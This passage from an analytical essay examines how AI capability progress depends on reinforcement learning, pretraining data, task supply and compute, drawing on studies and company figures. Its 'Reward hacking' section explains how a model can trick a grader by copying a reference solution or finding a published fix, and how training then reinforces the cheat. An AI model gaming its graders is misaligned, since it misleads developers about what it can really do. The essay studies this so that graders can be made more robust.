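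The pretraining data still had to introduce the new setting. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could apply its arithmetic to word problems about unfamiliar subjects. Reinforcement learning produced transfer when simple problems on the new subject made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1 percent or less. Their corpus had 10 billion tokens, so 1 percent is about 100 million. It isn't clear whether the share or the absolute amount matters. One percent of a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's would be 330 billion tokens, which would be hard to collect for a rare occupation, whereas 100 million might be feasible.

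There is less evidence of transfer between real subjects. DeepScaleR was trained on mathematics, and Yang tested it on 542 programming problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, it did better than its starting model on the first attempt. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it did significantly worse at every number of attempts up to 64. The tighter limit cut off between 61 and 82 percent of the answers from DeepScaleR and ProRL, compared with half of their starting model's. Training on mathematics carried over to programming, but it also made the model write longer answers, which cost more to generate.

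Both subjects allow automatic checking and rely on step-by-step reasoning, so transfer between them is the easiest case. In a pilot study with software tools, He and colleagues found early signs that whole tasks are better practice there too. None of this work measures how practice in mathematics affects legal drafting or the ability to judge whether an assumed growth rate is sensible.

### From small models to frontier systems

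Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and much of it from models with fewer than 8 billion. Frontier systems are far larger and are trained on a wider range of tasks. A better base model occasionally succeeds at more of the hard tasks, so reinforcement learning has more successes to reinforce. Yang's 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss where the 1.5-billion-parameter ones did, which fits this explanation, but their training also differed in other ways. We therefore can't infer from the results for small models how much a frontier system gains.

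The distinction between reliability and ability probably also breaks down on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99 percent per step, the model succeeds 37 percent of the time. The training has only made known steps more reliable, yet the model can now do a task it almost never completed before. This would look like a new ability even when measured by pass@256, because the original model had less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding within 256 attempts. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the contrast less extreme.

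In 2026, frontier systems produced new results in research mathematics. A correct proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data, and guessing one is nearly impossible, so these results show that models can do more than repeat solutions they have read. They don't show where the ability came from, because a frontier system combines a stronger base model with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and sometimes many parallel attempts, and any of these could be responsible. If a proof turns up only once in thousands of attempts, reinforcement learning may not explain it, since small base models often do as well as models trained with reinforcement learning when both are given very many attempts.

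To isolate what reinforcement learning contributes, a developer would have to give the base model the same problems, number of attempts and means of checking the answers. Even then, success in mathematics would be weak evidence that reinforcement learning can fill gaps in the training data for laboratory science or business, where computers can check much less of the work.

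## How post-training scales with compute and with the supply of tasks

Reinforcement learning uses up both compute and tasks. Developers increased the compute very quickly in 2024 and 2025, and reasoning models improved quickly too. Post-training can make up for a shortage of text only if more compute keeps improving the models and someone can supply enough good tasks to train them on.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's graphs

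In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning yields poor returns. A developer can devote more compute to a reasoning model either by giving it more reinforcement learning, which requires the extra compute once, or by letting it write more reasoning before each answer, which requires extra compute every time someone uses the model.

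Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both plot o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against compute, over a hundredfold range. With 100 times more thinking, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points when spent on thinking and about half as much when spent on training, so training needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

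100 times more thinking ≈ 10,000 times more reinforcement learning

Later graphs fit this ratio. OpenAI's graph for o3 covers a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, from early versions of o1 to the finished o3. Over that range, the score on another version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 percent. The finished o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens, as the ratio predicts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on a software test and a science test, but Ord only infers that GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, so this comparison only weakly supports the ratio.

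One likely cause is that the model gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens before getting a single pass-or-fail verdict. That verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits if the model succeeds 2 percent of the time. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

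The early gains were still cheap because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. That is 9 percent more for an improvement that would otherwise triple the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A graph xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

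Ord also estimates what it would take to match a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He equates that with 1,000 times more thinking, and so with a million times more reinforcement learning. His conversion from pretraining to thinking is shaky, because in the Hex study that Aschenbrenner relied on and Ord also cites, 16 times more thinking replaced ten times more training. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would equal 256 times more thinking, or about 65,000 times more reinforcement learning. That is about a fifteenth of Ord's figure, but a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining still couldn't afford it.

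### Whether longer thinking stays expensive

Reasoning models also outperform their base models when they don't write longer answers. Ord accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built on.

| Test | Total gain, in points | Gain at the same answer length | Gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
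| Mathematics (MATH level 5) | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mathematics (mock AIME) | 49 | 4 | 45 |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, but they came from a first-generation model with little reinforcement learning. Comparing o1 with o3 shows that more training kept improving results at a fixed answer length. A model that needs a third as many tokens also costs less to run on every answer.

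Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises the broader objection that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in a year and a half to two years.

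Some of the saving comes from distilling larger models' reasoning into smaller ones. Some also comes from training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and from newer chips that do the same work for less money. The measured trend may overstate the saving, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a very small model may never be able to handle complicated work.

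Falling costs are more useful to people who want last year's abilities than to those who want the newest ones, because the first model to manage a hard task may still need a lot of reasoning to do it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that access to the most capable models will become more expensive, while smaller, cheaper models quickly match what today's best models can do.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, questions whether rising inference costs are a problem. A financial model that takes an analyst ten hours costs ten times as much in wages as one that takes an hour. If an AI model also uses ten times as many tokens on the longer job, its cost relative to the analyst's stays the same, and that kind of growth can continue. Costs become a limit only if they rise relative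 to human wages. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a similar relative cost, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. Ord suspects the opposite. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues in another essay that the cost of AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Settling the disagreement would require measuring how cost and task length have grown on the same tasks.

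### How far the compute can still grow

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, predicted when the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute would end. OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. DeepSeek-R1, a model comparable to o1, had used about 6 × 10^23 operations for reinforcement learning, while the largest complete training runs used more than 10^26. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close a gap of that size in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

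The estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used 20 percent as much compute as its pretraining was probably too high, since DeepSeek later reported 3.75 percent for the closely related R1-Zero. Closing a gap five times wider would have taken only about three months longer. If xAI's graph is accurate, Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute matched its pretraining compute even sooner than either figure implies.

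Under Ord's ratio, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, has the same effect as about 32 times more thinking. Increasing it fourfold a year has the same effect as only twice as much thinking. Most of the boost from adding reinforcement learning compute would therefore be over, unless developers find ways to get more from the same compute.

Labs have probably found some ways to make reinforcement learning more efficient since o1. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was such a small part of o1's training cost, and that Ord's ratio comes from a few points on one company's graphs. Epoch also objected that the compute axis had no numbers, but this objection is weaker now that Ord has added a version of the o1 graphs with the relative compute marked. Nearly all of the training evidence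 still comes from a single mathematics competition, however.

### The S-shaped curve

The largest public study of the question is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, most of whose experiments ran at Meta. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one AI chip. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

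success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team's best recipe had a B of about 2 in one set of runs, which means the success rate rises quickly and then almost stops improving.

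| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

A developer can fit the curve early in a run and predict the rest. The team fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours closely matched the projection. Developers can therefore compare methods in short trials, although the best method in a short trial isn't always the best in a long one.

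Some changes raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test, because rounding errors had been distorting the training signal. A better training objective and larger batches of problems also raised it. When the team let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended higher, which supports Ord's view that much of the benefit comes through longer thinking. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which is further evidence that pretraining and post-training are complements.

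Other choices, such as how the algorithm averages and rescales rewards, mostly changed the speed. But the line between choices that affect speed and choices that affect the ceiling is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists the choice of which problems to repeat as affecting speed, but in one experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved 90 percent of the time also raised the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed single improvements from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved.

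Epoch AI uses this study to argue against Ord. On comparable tests, the improved recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the standard algorithm. If OpenAI's methods had improved that much since o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would now help about as much as a tenfold increase in thinking did. But the study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its methods have improved that much.

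*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for reinforcement learning follow power laws in compute, as they do in pretraining.

The curve describes one model trained on one fixed set of problems, and the Meta team increased compute by training on that set repeatedly. The curve's ceiling therefore doesn't limit reinforcement learning in general, but it suggests that a developer who keeps the same tasks will soon gain very little from extra compute. OpenAI's scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the company could have changed the tasks and the model along the way. The supply of new tasks may therefore matter as much as the supply of chips.

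### What a task costs

A task for reinforcement learning (RL) consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The model works on the task in an RL environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with tools to edit it. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published a study of the market for these environments and tasks in Epoch AI's newsletter, based on input from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. In one of their examples, the model has to build a table of revenue by region in an imitation of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution.

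Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complicated software tasks cost about $20,000. The environments cost extra, with a simple copy of a website at roughly $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Developers pay four or five times more for exclusive use. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

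If each task costs $2,000 and environments cost nothing extra, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks. That is about nine times as many problems as the Meta team used, but spread evenly over 500 occupations, it is only 1,000 per occupation. The developer also has to pay for training, and the start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 in compute on each task.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
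|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million |

Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. At $200 per task, training compute would use up most of that budget, so the cost of tasks wouldn't be the limit. It also makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then waste $2,400 training on a bad one. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion, however, because it builds environments.

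Tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model, which restricts the supply further. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 percent of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128. A task that the model never solves might be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with no successes yet, because the model may learn to solve them later in training, and dropping tasks once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Developers have to keep buying harder tasks because a task loses its value when models get good at it, whereas pretraining text stays useful from one model to the next.

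The interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. For example, a contractor may have a language model write a task, or submit one without verifying it. Another interviewee complained of hastily built copies of websites, in which a model would practise on bugs that the real sites don't have. Many interviewees sell or build environments, so they may exaggerate how hard the work is. But a shortage of careful supervision would explain why one founder said that revenue was held back by the difficulty of expanding production at the required quality, not by a lack of customers.

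Developers can also reuse a model's successful attempts in an environment as examples for midtraining or fine-tuning. Some build their own environments to avoid paying suppliers' margins and to keep their plans secret.

### Reward hacking

A grader measures something close to what the developer wants, but rarely exactly that. If a model can get a high score without doing the work, reinforcement learning will train it to take the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a software task, for example, the model might find the published solution online or open a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. In the Excel example, it might copy the reference solution from a folder.

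Suppose a model honestly solves a task in 2 percent of its attempts and tricks the grader in another 2 percent. Then half of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. If cheating is easier to repeat than honest work, it will soon make up most of the successes. The measured success rate rises throughout, so the developer may think the training is going well.

Reward hacking limits data quality much as wrong answers in a textbook would, except that the model actively searches for the errors. If graders for a fifth of the 500,000 tasks had errors the model could exploit, the developer would have spent $200 million on those tasks and $240 million on compute to teach the model bad habits. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.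 Builders have to repeatedly test and fix each grader to achieve it.

### Work without a clear test

No program can grade a judgement like the analyst's choice of growth rate. Even in programming, some solutions that pass the same tests may be much easier to maintain than others. Training only on what a program can check would improve the part of the work that people can already specify precisely.

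Developers therefore also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a human expert writes and another model applies. A rubric for the growth rate might ask whether the analyst compared it with the company's past growth, used figures for the whole industry and explained any difference. Developers can then grade written work, and a partial score can distinguish two attempts that would both fail a strict test. But a model could satisfy every criterion and still choose a foolish rate, so the rubric has to anticipate what a good analyst would notice.

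Model graders also make mistakes, which matter most on hard tasks. If a grader judges 95 percent of attempts correctly and a model succeeds in 20 of 1,000, the grader accepts 19 of the good attempts and 49 of the 980 bad ones, so 72 percent of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the model succeeds half the time, only 5 percent of the accepted attempts are wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts because they don't favour any particular behaviour, but consistent mistakes do more damage. If a grader always gives higher scores to long, confident explanations, the model will learn to write them.

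Better grading also takes more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats reward quality as something a developer can improve with more compute, and counts the compute used for judging as part of the training budget. A developer who can't build a reliable grader can use fine-tuning instead, which needs only one good example of how to do each task. But people have to provide those examples for work that models can't yet do well.

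### Building tasks automatically

If models could build environments and graders, a task would cost little more than the computing needed to make it. Much of the research in 2026 is aimed at this. *SPADE* (2026) describes several earlier systems that do such work. One turns programming-contest problems into families of reasoning tasks with adjustable difficulty, and another makes tasks from web pages at the scale of a pretraining corpus. A large stock of text could then supply tasks for post-training as well as data for pretraining.

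The first results are encouraging but limited. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generates small apps as environments for training models to operate software through a screen. Success rates rose as the number of environments grew from 240 to 480 to 969. The paper suggests that developers could continue the trend by generating more, but the evidence covers only two doublings and comes from tests on generated tasks.

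*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models of three sizes to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 generated environments, and each increase improved all three models' results on a standard test. The paper describes the returns as diminishing because the first increase helped more than the second. But the first added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the experiment can't show much about how soon the returns run out.

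The variety of tasks may matter more than their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones of four kinds, such as working out a program's output or inferring the program from examples. The model trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics, which neither set covered, and solved more programming problems when given ten attempts at each. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: adding tasks within one environment teaches a model to do well under a single set of rules, so it needs new environments to learn from different rules. A thousand more tasks in Excel may therefore help less than a few tasks in each of many programs.

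These systems work in mathematics, programming and simulated software, where a program can usually check the result. A model could generate thousands of spreadsheets, each with a hidden error, and reward another model for finding it. It can't reliably decide whether a growth rate is reasonable, because that requires the judgement the training is supposed to teach. For tasks like this, a developer still has to pay experienced analysts to write the rubrics and check the graders.

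## How much recent progress came from data, models and post-training

Since 2023, leading developers have used more compute, newer text, modified model designs and more post-training, usually all in the same release, so a finished model's test scores can't show which of these helped most. The effect of post-training is especially hard to isolate. A reader of tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* points out that post-training became more effective from one generation to the next, and perhaps more focused on the tests people use for comparison, while outsiders can't examine the base models.

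Researchers can separate some of the causes of progress by training small models and changing one factor at a time. For large models, the best evidence is the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 on how well their models predicted text before any reinforcement learning.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a published model recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe consists of the network's design, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, and the training settings. Patel and Han then trained models using different combinations of recipe and corpus, such as a 2019 recipe with a 2025 corpus, with up to 10^19 operations per model.

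The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, one of the newest, came from crawls of the whole web. Its developers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Small models' scores on such tests are noisy, so Patel and Han repeated the training several times from different random starting points. They expressed each improvement as the factor by which it reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. The yearly rates in the table come from their totals.

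| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Saving in compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Better models | 3.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Both together, if independent | 44 times | 1.9 times |

The gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from models. The two gains were nearly independent, since adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the corpus accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores. A better corpus helped old and new recipes about equally.

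The experiment measures the quality of text much more than its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations will train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus was big enough for that without repetition, so it must have done worse because of what it contained. The twelvefold saving is evidence that choosing text well matters a great deal, but not that developers were running short of text.

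The saving from data is probably smaller for a frontier model, mainly because of scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about a million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and bad text wastes it, while a large one can take in almost any text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also forces a long run to repeat its text too often.

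The saving from better models is probably larger. Many design changes prevent large training runs from failing but don't reduce the compute a small run needs, so a change that saves nothing at 10^19 operations might be indispensable at 10^25. Some changes keep training stable over months and across many thousands of chips. Others reduce the memory a model needs or, as in DeepSeek-V4, let it use only some of its parameters for each token.

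The choice of tests may also have exaggerated the contribution of data. Developers of recent corpora select text by its measured effect on test results, so part of the gain could come from text that suits multiple-choice questions. None of the ten tests involves the long, independent work that developers now want from models, and the experiment did not include post-training.

Patel and Han worry about what happens if pretraining progress comes mostly from more and better text. A developer can improve a fixed collection only so far, and unless synthetic data can extend it, the main source of the gains they measured would run out. They didn't test synthetic data and say they have no active reason to expect it to fail. They also relay a more hopeful point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Researchers made many past improvements in corpora by trial and error, training models on different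 text and comparing the results. AI systems could do a lot of that work, so the search for better text might speed up even as the supply of new text shrinks.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

A combined saving of 1.9 times a year is lower than earlier estimates, which put the gain from better algorithms at roughly three to four times a year. Over the same six years, a gain of three times a year would have compounded to a factor of 729, compared with 44.

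Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar gap. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual innovations in small models and added results from other papers, but together these explained a gain of less than 100-fold. They attributed most of the rest to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, today's standard design, because the advantage of transformers grows with compute.

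The size of an efficiency gain therefore depends on the scale at which someone measures it. But the switch to transformers can't explain why Patel and Han's figure is low, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from many other innovations depended little on scale.

Estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) bases its estimates on the test scores of finished models. They are higher than those in earlier work, though broadly consistent with them, and like MIRI's, they include some gains from post-training.

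### GPT-4.5 and the base model behind o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It disappointed people who had hoped for another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It did worse on mathematics and programming than o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, and many observers concluded that bigger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile.

According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning developers, OpenAI's engineers judged the model mainly by its loss on internal code that they had kept out of the training data. Public tests had become unreliable for this purpose because large models' training data often included the questions or close variants of them.

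In January 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), which claimed that OpenAI's next flagship models, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, all started from GPT-4o rather than a new base model. It attributed 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. It also said that OpenAI had had problems with pretraining and had now fixed them. (This is Dylan Patel, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the experiment with Han.)

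This report comes from outsiders, as does Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The two are consistent, since a company that builds on an old base model saves the cost of training a new one. If both are right, the long gap between OpenAI's successful base models is poor evidence of a data limit, because the company would have made few serious attempts at a better one in that time. Technical trouble or the low cost of post-training could explain why it made so few.

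Kourabi and Patel say that other developers, including Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, gained a lot from larger pretraining runs in the same period. They estimate that Google used less than 5 percent as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. Yet the model scored very close to o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and o3 scored 147.1 in April, with overlapping margins of error.

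Two companies reached about the same level within weeks of each other, one relying mostly on pretraining and the other, apparently, on heavy post-training of an older base. That supports the idea that pretraining and post-training can partly substitute for each other. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering, and a small amount of reinforcement learning may be enough to get much of the benefit.

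### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits to AI development based partly on loss. The figures are useful here because they track pretraining separately from most of what follows it.

The article uses the term log-perplexity, which is the same thing as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averaging the results gives the log-perplexity. Reversing the logarithm turns it back into a typical probability for the correct token:

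typical probability = e^(−log-perplexity)

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI measured all of them on the same part of its internal codebase, which the models hadn't trained on.

The rate of improvement was very uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's level to a log-perplexity of 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and just under one at the second.

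Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base model hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then started to improve again with GPT-5.3. This agrees well with the SemiAnalysis report by Kourabi and Patel, who wrote about a month before GPT-5.3 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining.

OpenAI confirms the acceleration and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that helped with the work. OpenAI therefore probably returned to much larger pretraining runs in 2026. This has not been established, because the company doesn't disclose how many parameters or tokens the new models have, and better methods could have produced some of the same fall in loss.

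Raschka concludes that pretraining isn't plateauing, which the figures support. He would still like to see the same graph with training compute in place of dates, which would be more informative about a data limit. Developers can lower the loss without new text by enlarging the model, so there could be a shortage of text even while the loss falls, and it would show up only as a rise in the compute needed to lower the loss further.

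The measure may also be unreliable because it covers only code, which is unusually plentiful and easy to check, so a shortage of text in other fields could go unnoticed. A developer can also lower the loss on code by putting more code into the training mixture. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its oldest models' skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability because of what they trained on.

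The way a model splits text into tokens also affects its measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even if the model is just as good. For example, if the new tokens were 5 percent longer on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

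Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since the set of test code is small. Microsoft provided a partial check by measuring its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer. The result was 0.819, which Microsoft places in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so at least one other developer has reached a similar level.

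Finally, nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Some code is as unpredictable as any other text, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If the floor were 0.5, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37 percent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.7, the figure would be 71 percent. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, even if they keep getting better, so a future plateau in this series wouldn't prove that text had run out.

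### Loss and test scores compared

Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports these values for OpenAI's models:

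| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, as they should if they share a base model. Two separate base models could happen to be equally good, but three nearly equal values make the SemiAnalysis account considerably more believable, at least for o1 and o3.

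Better prediction of code therefore explains almost none of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. Post-training is the obvious candidate, although Ord argues that much of its benefit comes from longer and more expensive answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also barely differed in loss, according to IT之家, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The table also makes GPT-4.5 look better. It scored ten points more than GPT-4o, released nine months earlier. Non-reasoning models have gained about six points a year on the public ECI, which would predict a gain of four or five points over that period. Better post-training probably contributed, and the two indexes aren't identical. Still, GPT-4.5 seems to have been a good non-reasoning model that came out just after reasoning models had raised expectations.

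If pretraining and post-training are complements, the better base models of 2026 should have made reinforcement learning more productive. This seems to fit Pachocki's report that OpenAI had tested its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results started to appear once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

Mowshowitz accepts the story but does not think it shows that lower loss caused the jump, because everything else about the models was improving too. To separate the effect of lower loss from the other improvements, OpenAI would have to give an older base model the same post-training as the newer one and test it on the same problems.

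### The capability record

The ECI has risen as follows, by Epoch AI's figures. The tables it has published at different times differ slightly.

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has gained about 14 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the rate was about 16 points a year, which is close enough to count as the same trend.

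The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best. They showed a one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate.

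Reasoning probably contributed less than the eight points a year that separate the overall rate of improvement (14 points) from that of non-reasoning models (six). Once reasoning models did better, developers had little reason to put their best base models and most careful training into anything else. The six points a year therefore don't measure how fast models would have improved if developers had put the same effort into pretraining alone.

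Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. In an investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz summarises the investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors).

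The evidence for this is difficult to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The public models alone can defensibly be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

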